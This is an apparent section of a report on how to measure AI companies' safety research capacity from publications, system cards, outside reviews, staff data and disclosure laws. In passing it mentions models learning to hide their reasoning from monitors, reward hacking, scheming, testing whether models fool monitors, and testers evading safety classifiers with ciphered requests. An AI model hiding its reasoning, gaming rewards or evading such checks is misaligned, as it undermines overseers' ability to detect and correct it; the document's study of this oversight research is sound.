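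AI labour makes headcounts less comparable between rich and poor groups, and it may also change which people are scarce. If AI systems can write the code for an experiment but still need someone to choose the experiment and check the result, a group with five experienced researchers and a large AI budget may do more than a group with 20 junior researchers and no AI budget. The labour-market essay reports that recent advances in AI are already shifting demand towards senior people.

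Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, most of which aims to make models more capable. Neither figure shows how much of the company's safety research AI does. Safety research might benefit less from AI, because many of its questions have no automatic measure of success. Researchers might also hesitate to let a model run the tests used to judge whether similar models are deceptive.

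The limited evidence on safety tasks is consistent with this. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the weekly newsletter *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If other models have the same weakness, a safety team will get less research than a capabilities team from the same AI budget. Multiplying a company's safety staff by its overall gain from AI would then overstate how much research they can do.

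## What AI companies publish about safety

Google published more AI safety articles than any other company from 2019 to 2024, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which applies its broad definition of safety to companies too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

| Company | Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 363 |
| Microsoft | United States | 326 |
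| IBM | United States | 241 |
| Amazon | United States | 194 |
| Tencent | China | 162 |
| Alibaba | China | 125 |
| Meta | United States | 124 |
| Bosch | Germany | 93 |
| Nvidia | United States | 83 |
| Baidu | China | 76 |

The ten companies' articles add up to 1,787, or about 3% of the world total. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together published as many as Google.

The ranking mostly reflects how much AI research each company publishes. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* lists 11,213 AI articles for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 10,706 for Microsoft, 7,978 for IBM, 4,915 for Tencent and 4,316 for Alibaba. Each of the five has about 3% as many safety articles as AI articles. The two sets of figures may cover different years, so 3% is only a rough estimate of safety's share. Still, the wide gap between the American and Chinese national shares doesn't appear among these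 companies. Huawei is an exception, with almost as many AI articles as Tencent but at most 76 safety articles, since it is missing from the top ten.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic are missing

ETO's broad definition favours large companies that study many kinds of AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic do little work on subjects such as image recognition or lending software. They also publish much less in total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with 64 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, Anthropic with 62 and Google DeepMind with 969, after splitting credit for each paper among its authors. Even if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper had been about safety, neither company would have reached Baidu's 76 in ETO's count.

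ETO's figures stop at the end of 2024, so they leave out more recent research. The Future of Life Institute's list of research relevant to extreme risks has 46 items from Anthropic, and 28 of them date from 2025 or the first five months of 2026. So do 14 of the 28 items from OpenAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish research on their own websites, which catalogues of academic papers cover poorly. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected the company's research from its website. Their data also lacked the full record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. The OpenAI papers they counted had 17,709 citations in total, so this gap greatly reduced OpenAI's apparent influence.

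### Three studies of company research

Three studies have tried to measure company research more directly. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper on safe AI development if it was on a company's website or its first author worked for the company. They also searched preprints for safety terms in the title.

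The team found 80 papers. Its original total was 61 because an error in its code excluded some preprints. The total was corrected in September 2024, but the institute's web page still gives the original figure.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only one was about model organisms, and none was about multi-agent safety or control. The study can't show what share of company research is about safety, because the team didn't count papers on other subjects.

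Strauss and colleagues also counted papers on other subjects, but only within generative AI. They found 9,439 papers from six American universities and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They selected papers with safety-related keywords and had a language model check them, which left 1,178 on safety and reliability. Companies contributed to 383 of these and universities to 795, before the team split credit by author.

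Safety and reliability made up 16% of company research and 12% of university research, after splitting credit. Calculating the company share from the paper's tables may give 20% instead, because the rows labelled as all generative AI research appear to leave out the safety papers. Companies worked mainly on alignment and testing models, while universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities.

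*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an online analysis, covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Gemini model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. Over time, safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

These trends are uncertain. OpenAI's 59 posts are spread over ten years, so a few misjudged titles could noticeably change its share. The analysis also left out Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company publishes many safety posts. DeepMind's index of papers is less selective than a company blog, so the two aren't equivalent.

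The Future of Life Institute's list gives a different impression of Anthropic.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Anthropic's safety output nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while safety's share of its posts fell. For example, a company that goes from 10 safety posts out of 12 to 20 out of 40 doubles its safety output, but the share drops from 83% to 50%. The number of safety posts is more useful than the share for judging research capacity, because extra product posts lower the share without reducing the company's ability to do safety research. The numbers are small, though, and entries added after the institute took over the list in mid-2025 may reflect slightly different judgements.

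### How the rules change one company's total

Suppose one company releases five pieces of safety research in early 2024. The studies would count them differently.

| Research | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability paper by company staff, on its website | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment paper by company staff, on its website, titled only with the name of a new method | 1 | 1 | 0 |
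| Jailbreak preprint led by a university, with one of four authors from the company | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Website post on whether users become dependent on a chatbot | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-page website post on a failed interpretability experiment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **4.25** | **3** |

Delaney and colleagues leave out research that a company shares only as a post. They also exclude the university-led preprint because it doesn't meet their authorship criterion. Strauss and colleagues include posts and give partial credit for joint papers. Classifying papers by title misses the alignment paper because its title doesn't mention safety.

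The way papers are selected for a count can leave out a whole research team's work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but they note that DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between agents. Some of the team's relevant papers had first authors from other institutions, weren't on DeepMind's website or had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that didn't contain the search terms.

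### Short posts and long projects

All of these counts give a short post the same weight as a long project. A post about a failed experiment might take two people a week, while a new way to examine a model's internal activity might take 20 people two years, or about a thousand times as much work. A company could also raise its total by publishing one project as ten posts.

Splitting credit by author doesn't solve this, because the shares still add up to one for each item. Counting authors would help a little, since it would give the larger project ten times the weight of the post, but it would still ignore how long each took. The best simple alternative is probably to read the items and estimate the months of work behind each, which is feasible for a list as short as the Future of Life Institute's.

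Some important research isn't counted because Strauss and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's research list both exclude system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. OpenAI told the institute that it now puts research on monitoring models' written reasoning in its system cards. One update described how the company had accidentally graded that reasoning while training some released models, which could have taught them to hide what they were doing. OpenAI corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Finding and fixing such a fault is good evidence of research capacity, even if the work never becomes a paper.

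Research plans are a better guide to a team's future work than another year of paper counts, and they take little time to read. In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team explained in two forum posts that it was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of more practical methods, which it would judge partly by performance on test tasks. A funder who looked only at the team's papers from 2023 and 2024 would have a poor idea of what it planned to work on next.

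### What companies gain from safety research

What a company publishes also depends on what it stands to gain. For each kind of safety research, Delaney and colleagues considered whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Their analysis mainly covers reasons to do the research, whether or not a company publishes it.

| Research | Papers | Possible gains | Possible drawbacks |
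|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | More helpful products and fewer offensive answers | Some methods would take years to pay off |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help improve models | May hasten rules requiring explainable decisions |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show customers and regulators | A failed test could harm the company's reputation |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little commercial benefit | Alarming publicity and possible legal liability |
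| Control | 0 | May allow use of models that the company can't fully trust | Publicity about the idea that its models may have harmful intentions |

The number of papers fits these incentives fairly well, but the researchers proposed this explanation after counting the papers, so the fit is weak evidence for it. They also left out what staff and leaders personally care about. They suggest that Anthropic's many interpretability papers may reflect its values and history more than commercial incentives.

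The data from Strauss and colleagues provide a better test, because they include universities, which don't sell the models. If companies favor research that is useful to them, they should do relatively more work than universities on faults that make a product worse, and relatively less on harms that mainly affect other people. After splitting credit, companies had 24 papers on accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors, and universities had 28. Universities published more than twice as much overall, so accuracy made up about twice as large a share of company research as of university research. Misinformation made up a smaller share of company research, with 8 papers from companies and 53 from universities.

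Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harms of AI products already in use, partly because publishing such findings could expose them to lawsuits. They found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. But the figure for universities was only 6%, so commercial motives can't explain most of the neglect. Universities may do little of this research because they can't see how people use the products. Their search used a short list of keywords, so both percentages are probably too low.

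Based on their analysis, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do more research on control if outsiders showed that it was promising, but that research on model organisms would grow little, except perhaps at Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, the MATS mentors from all three companies covered both subjects by 2026. The prediction about model organisms was therefore probably too pessimistic, although mentoring a few fellows takes far fewer resources than setting up a research team.

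A company's publications are an uneven guide to what research it can do, because they also depend on its incentives. Many good interpretability papers show that a company has people who can do interpretability, but a lack of papers on multi-agent safety may only mean that it had no reason to write them or [chose not to publish](#) them. If a new law required tests for collusion between AI agents, DeepMind's game theory team could probably start sooner than its safety papers suggest.

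Delaney and colleagues note that companies may have reason to design evaluations that their own models can pass. Ten papers on evaluations could therefore show less ability to find dangerous behaviour than one paper in which a company reports a serious fault in its own model. For funders, knowing companies' incentives is most useful when choosing which topics to support. Funding research on human feedback may duplicate work that companies would do anyway, while safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, may progress slowly without outside support.

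### Chinese companies

Chinese companies publish a fair amount of safety research under a broad definition but very little under a narrow one. ETO's broad count includes 125 articles from Alibaba for 2019 to 2024, while the Future of Life Institute's narrower list has four items from 2023 to May 2026, three of them since the start of 2025. The institute found none from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The same contrast exists for Meta, which has 124 articles in ETO's count and nine items on the institute's list. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are not among the nine companies the institute covers, so they have no comparable narrow count.

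The companies with zeros may still do safety work. Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished strategy for extreme risks and a formal process for managing risks, including scheming, from models it uses internally. The institute also credits Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. Outsiders can't check most of this, so it is much weaker evidence of research capacity than a published experiment. But it suggests that Z.ai has at least some people who understand the problem.

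The institute's count may also be out of date. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which AI agents score well without doing the task as intended. It also reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. A new department could add research capacity long before it publishes anything, or it could mostly handle content moderation and legal compliance. Reading its job advertisements would be a quick way to find out which.

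Chinese companies also contribute to safety research by releasing models that others can study. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models, and DeepSeek has released copies of models saved partway through training. Researchers can use those copies to study when an unwanted behaviour first appears, which is impossible with only the finished model. Any resulting papers are counted under the researchers' own institutions, so they don't add to DeepSeek's total, which is zero.

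## Safety work that AI companies do not publish

Publications show only part of the safety research that AI companies do. Companies keep some of the rest secret and never write up much of what remains. This difference matters for estimating research capacity. A company could quickly give a regulator a secret report, but findings that only two engineers remember take time to reconstruct, and the company loses them if those engineers leave.

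### What stays internal

Routine safety work rarely leads to a paper. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a profile of the company's safety teams, lists a mitigations team whose tasks include banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. An engineer might notice that a model has started helping with a new kind of scam, change its training and check that the problem is gone. This work is useful, but other researchers would learn little from a paper about it. Failed experiments also tend to go unreported, because writing them up takes time and earns little credit.

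Some teams may now be doing more unpublished safety work. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has come to focus "more on landing things in production", according to its first major update in nearly two years (Shah and Farquhar, 2026, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*). A team that makes this shift may publish less while doing more to make the company's models safer.

Companies also keep some findings secret because sharing them could be dangerous. Speaking for himself in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that tests of whether models can help people build weapons of mass destruction produce a lot of hazardous information. He added that many outside evaluators probably have weaker information security than Google. He was less sure whether companies should also keep their algorithmic progress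 secret, but pointed out that doing so would limit what they could tell outsiders.

Safety research also has a reason for secrecy that most fields lack, because describing a safeguard can help someone get around it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include misaligned models among those who might exploit such details. Shah mentioned a similar worry when explaining why companies might remove alignment research from training data. A company with an unusually good system for monitoring its models might therefore publish very little about it.

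Tests of unreleased models may become a larger part of the safety work that companies do not publish. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They report that 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In their more detailed breakdown, however, only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep models internal was that releasing them would help competitors. Those who expected release mostly pointed to the need for revenue. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the results are weak evidence about AI researchers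 in general.

AI companies sometimes publish test results for models they are still keeping internal. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and outsiders have no list of the models that a company tested and never mentioned.

### Signs that companies publish less

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of experimental AI papers with at least one author who worked for a company peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. The study covered 56,800 papers from five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) between 2014 and 2024, and used a language model to identify which ones had company authors.

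A smaller company share doesn't necessarily mean that companies publish fewer papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the company share would have had to fall by about 45% before the number of company papers fell. Coakley and colleagues write that the number has declined, but they measured only the share. Universities may have expanded faster than companies. Some company researchers may also now publish on their employers' websites instead of at conferences, and the study doesn't cover those websites. The study includes all AI research, so the trend for safety papers could be different.

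At all five conferences in 2024, papers with company authors were more likely than purely academic papers to explain how the researchers split their data for training and testing, but less likely to link to their code. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now choose to publish work that no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, each paper may be quite informative, but the papers as a group have become less representative of what company researchers do.

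#### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google has tightened its rules on publishing AI research at least twice. In 2023, according to DP Tribune, it decided to release AI papers only after it had had a chance to use their findings in its products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported tougher rules at DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new process could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that researchers could not publish some papers at all.

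The claim most relevant to safety is that DeepMind held back unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, these included work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind's defence, as summarised by the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, included its policy of responsible disclosure, which means giving a developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the company also said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research.

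All these accounts come from the same newspaper report, so they don't independently confirm each other. Seven scientists' accounts are enough to show that some staff found publishing harder, but not how many papers DeepMind stopped or how many of those were about safety.

DeepMind's entries in the Future of Life Institute's list of safety research fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which fits the reports of stricter review. But DeepMind has seven entries for the first five months of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year. The rules may have held back little safety research, or some delayed papers may now have come out. The numbers are too small to tell which.

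Deciding whether to publish safety studies based on their results does more damage than delaying all of them equally. If DeepMind ran ten safety tests on Gemini and published only the seven that the model passed, readers would see most of the work but still get a badly mistaken impression of the model's safety. They would also underestimate the team's skill, because finding the three faults was probably the best evidence of it.

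Strict rules may also drive researchers away. According to figures Nolan cites from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI staff, DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former employees gave other reasons too, including rivals' pay and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed. When researchers leave for another company, DeepMind may lose research capacity even if the field as a whole doesn't.

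#### What staff can say

Most of what outsiders know about withheld work comes from current and former staff, whose contracts can discourage them from speaking. In November 2026, DeepMind employees in London protested against clauses that banned them for life from criticising the company. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, says that dozens of staff had discussed the clauses on an internal platform. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports Google's reply that it doesn't enforce the clause against people who have left and has rewritten the contract for new staff. The protesters want it to change the old contracts as well. Until it does, someone with an old contract may reasonably prefer to stay silent, even if Google doesn't currently enforce the clause.

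WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on the harm AI might do to the economy. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says that Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, told colleagues that the economic research team faced tension between rigorous research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A company that hesitates to publish bad news about jobs has similar reasons to hesitate over bad news about its models, though this case is not direct evidence about safety research.

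### Indirect evidence of unpublished work

Evidence of unpublished research appears in other documents. Each kind of document shows something about a company's research capacity but has gaps that would mislead someone who relied on it alone.

**System cards.** In a system card, a company describes the safety tests it chooses to disclose and sometimes how it dealt with a fault. These descriptions can reveal skills that never appear in a paper, as when OpenAI explained how it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning. The company doesn't have to disclose how many people ran the tests, how long the tests took or which ones it abandoned. It can also produce an impressive card with a lot of outside help. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that helped test its models, including Gemini 3. DeepMind may be able to draw on these organisations'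 skills, but they are not part of its own research capacity.

**Incident disclosures.** A detailed account of an accident is good evidence that someone at the company could detect and diagnose it. The number of reported incidents is a much worse guide, because better monitoring finds more of them. Suppose Company A has ten incidents and detects eight, while Company B has twenty and detects four. If both report everything they detect, B appears to have half as many incidents as A when it has twice as many. Readers also need to know who did the diagnosis. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI turned to Redwood Research for part of the analysis, so the quality of that analysis is partly evidence about Redwood.

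**Outside reviews.** Outside reviewers can see work that the public can't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Charnock and colleagues say that Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered written and spoken questions. In a separate exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that Anthropic had built such systems and was willing to have them tested, but that its own staff had missed some of their weaknesses.

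British and American government testers have had similar access. Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. The testers found ways to evade the classifiers, for example by writing requests in cipher, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A good review is probably the strongest indirect evidence of research capacity, but the company usually decides what the reviewer sees, and the public may get only a redacted version of the findings. Shah favours such reviews anyway, because a few people who study the details at length can reach conclusions that a simple checklist would miss.

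**Securities filings.** Publicly traded companies have to report their finances, so their figures are more reliable than remarks in an interview. But they normally report research and development as a single amount, which doesn't show whether safety spending rose or fell, because an expensive training run could easily cost more than all of the company's safety researchers.

A job advertisement shows what a company wants to do next, often before it has published anything on the subject. If a company that has never published on control advertises for three engineers to build monitors for untrusted models, it is probably starting a team. The advertisement doesn't show whether anyone took the job, and a company may use one advertisement to fill several posts. Advertisements are most useful when an analyst saves them and checks staff profiles six months later.

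Former employees can supply numbers that companies leave out. For instance, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of 30 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI. He was well placed to know his colleagues, but he had already left and was critical of the company, and his count depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety.

Company reorganisations can make staff counts misleading. In August 2026, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. The move would reduce DeepMind's headcount by 90 and leave Google's unchanged. Its effect on research capacity would depend on whether the team kept its access to models and colleagues, and the loss of that access was one of the fears the move raised.

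#### How delays distort the picture

Papers come out some time after the work is finished, and the team may have grown in between. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year at DeepMind and 152% a year at Anthropic, which started from a much smaller base. If safety teams grew at the same rates, a paper published six months after the work ended would describe a DeepMind team 11% smaller than the one at publication, or an Anthropic team 37% smaller.

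The same publication delay therefore hides more research capacity at a faster-growing company. This assumes steady growth and that newcomers produce as much as established staff, which probably overstates newcomers' output. An analyst can estimate the delay for some studies by comparing a paper's date with the release dates of the models it tests. If a December paper tests only models released the previous winter, the work may have been finished months earlier, or the researchers may have chosen older models because they were cheaper.

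### What the law requires

Several state laws require AI companies to disclose more about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law goes further and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

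According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 also requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to submit summaries of these assessments every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to report how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Neither specifies exactly what a company should disclose about its internal models.

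None of these duties requires a company to report how many people work on safety or how much it spends on safety research, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a compliant company has 20 safety researchers or 200. A company could choose to mention staffing in its framework, and an auditor in Illinois might ask about it when checking whether the company can carry out its promises.

#### Proposals for internal models

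Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about models that companies use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. The questions cover the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff. One question is what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Others are how long models work without human direction and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its monitors.

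Companies could object that the answers would reveal trade secrets or make their safeguards easier to evade. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the details to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. For example, a company could tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. It would report benchmark scores with each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues accept that this can't fully protect a company's reputation if a regulator finds its practices worrying.

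The questions are meant to reveal risks, so the answers would measure research capacity only in part. The question about fooling monitors would be useful, since a company that has tested for this must have people who can design such tests. A list of the tasks that internal models perform could show whether AI systems do some of the company's alignment research, which a headcount leaves out. But no question covers the number of safety researchers or the computing power they receive. It would help to also ask how many safety studies the company completed in the past year and how many of those it published. The answer would not reveal any technical details.

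### Estimating one company's unpublished research

Without that information, an analyst can still compare a company's staff with its published output. Suppose an imaginary company released 12 pieces of safety research last year, and outsiders estimate that it has 50 to 80 full-time equivalent safety staff. The analyst must then assume how much of their time goes to research and how much work each publication takes. The figures below are invented.

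| | Little unpublished work | Middle case | Much unpublished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff (full-time equivalents) | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Share of their time spent on research | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Research effort in the year (person-months) | 300 | 468 | 672 |
| Publications | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Person-months behind each publication | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Published effort (person-months) | 216 | 144 | 72 |
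| Unpublished effort (person-months) | 84 | 324 | 600 |
| Unpublished share of research effort | 28% | 69% | 89% |

The company's total research effort could be from 1.4 to 9.3 times the effort behind its publications. The range is wide mainly because the assumed work per publication varies threefold, while the staff estimate varies by only 60%. To narrow it, an analyst could ask a few researchers how long their papers took, which may be easier than getting an exact headcount from the company.

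An unpublished share of 69% would include studies still in progress, failed experiments and internal tests that nobody thought worth writing up, so it would not mean that the company was concealing that much of its research. The estimate in the table also rests on the assumption that last year's publications came from last year's work. If the team has been growing quickly, some of those publications came from work done when it was smaller, and part of the apparent gap is only the delay between doing research and publishing it.

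The estimate leaves out time that staff don't spend on research. In the middle case, that is 40% of their time, or 312 person-months a year, which may go to product safeguards, management and hiring. In an emergency, the company could move some of those staff to a new research problem.

### Chinese companies and state laboratories

This method has to start from staff numbers, because multiplying published output doesn't work for a company that has published nothing. The Future of Life Institute's list has no research from DeepSeek or Z.ai, so multiplying their listed output by 9.3 still gives zero. An analyst who adjusted American companies' output for secrecy in this way but left the Chinese companies at zero would exaggerate the gap between the two countries.

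The reports of withheld research described above concern Google and OpenAI. The absence of similar reports about a Chinese company would be weak evidence that it publishes everything, since its staff may have fewer chances to talk to reporters or face greater risks if they do. Z.ai, for example, has an unpublished strategy for extreme risks. CAICT probably also has a good deal of unpublished evidence about the models it tests, since its reports rarely name them.

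Some Chinese companies let people download their models, so anyone with enough computing power can test those models for deception, examine their internal activity and see how easily further training removes their safeguards. These tests can show whether safety training worked, but not who designed it or how many other methods the company tried first. Outsiders may have a detailed system card for a closed American model, but they cannot examine its internal activity. Comparing the two countries' companies by their documents alone therefore favours the American ones, because it leaves out what outsiders can learn from downloaded models.

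State laboratories differ widely in how much reason they have to publish. Shanghai AI Lab builds part of its reputation on papers and public benchmarks, so its publications should reflect a reasonable share of its work, unlike those of a police institute or a military laboratory. Membership lists of standards committees give a little evidence about the more secretive bodies. A seat on TC260's safety working group suggests that an organisation has at least one relevant expert, but it doesn't show whether that expert has a team.

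American and British agencies can also keep work on dangerous capabilities secret. An analyst who added a large estimate for hidden research at Chinese state laboratories but none for their Western counterparts would be guessing about only one side. Because there is so little evidence about either, it is better to report published capacity separately and say that state-run capacity is unknown.

### Two biases in opposite directions

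Not publishing safety research makes a company's safety work look smaller than it is. But safety papers can improve a company's reputation, while papers on better training methods can help its competitors. This gives a company reason to publish a larger share of its safety research than of its other research, which makes safety look like a bigger part of its work than it is.

Suppose a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers, 60 of whom work on safety, and it publishes half of its safety research and a tenth of everything else. Its publications then represent the work of 30 safety researchers and 94 others, so safety makes up 24% of its published research but only 6% of its research staff. Counting publications would therefore understate the amount of safety research by half and overstate safety's share of the company's research by a factor of about four.

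Existing figures are consistent with safety's share of published research being inflated. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of five companies' published research on generative AI. Olson estimated that 3.4% of the staff at four companies worked on safety, but the total included sales and other staff who would never write papers. If a third of the employees were researchers, and all the safety staff were among them, safety would account for about 10% of research staff. The two estimates cover different companies and define safety differently, so the gap between 10% and 16% could easily have other causes.

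The size of the bias probably varies by topic. Interpretability research attracts recruits and rarely embarrasses the company, so it may look like a larger part of a company's safety work than it is. Publishing tests that expose faults in a company's own models poses more risk to its reputation, and according to DeepMind staff, a company may hold back unflattering results. If companies also become more protective of their algorithms, as Shah thought they might have reason to, safety's share of published research could rise even if no company hired more safety researchers.
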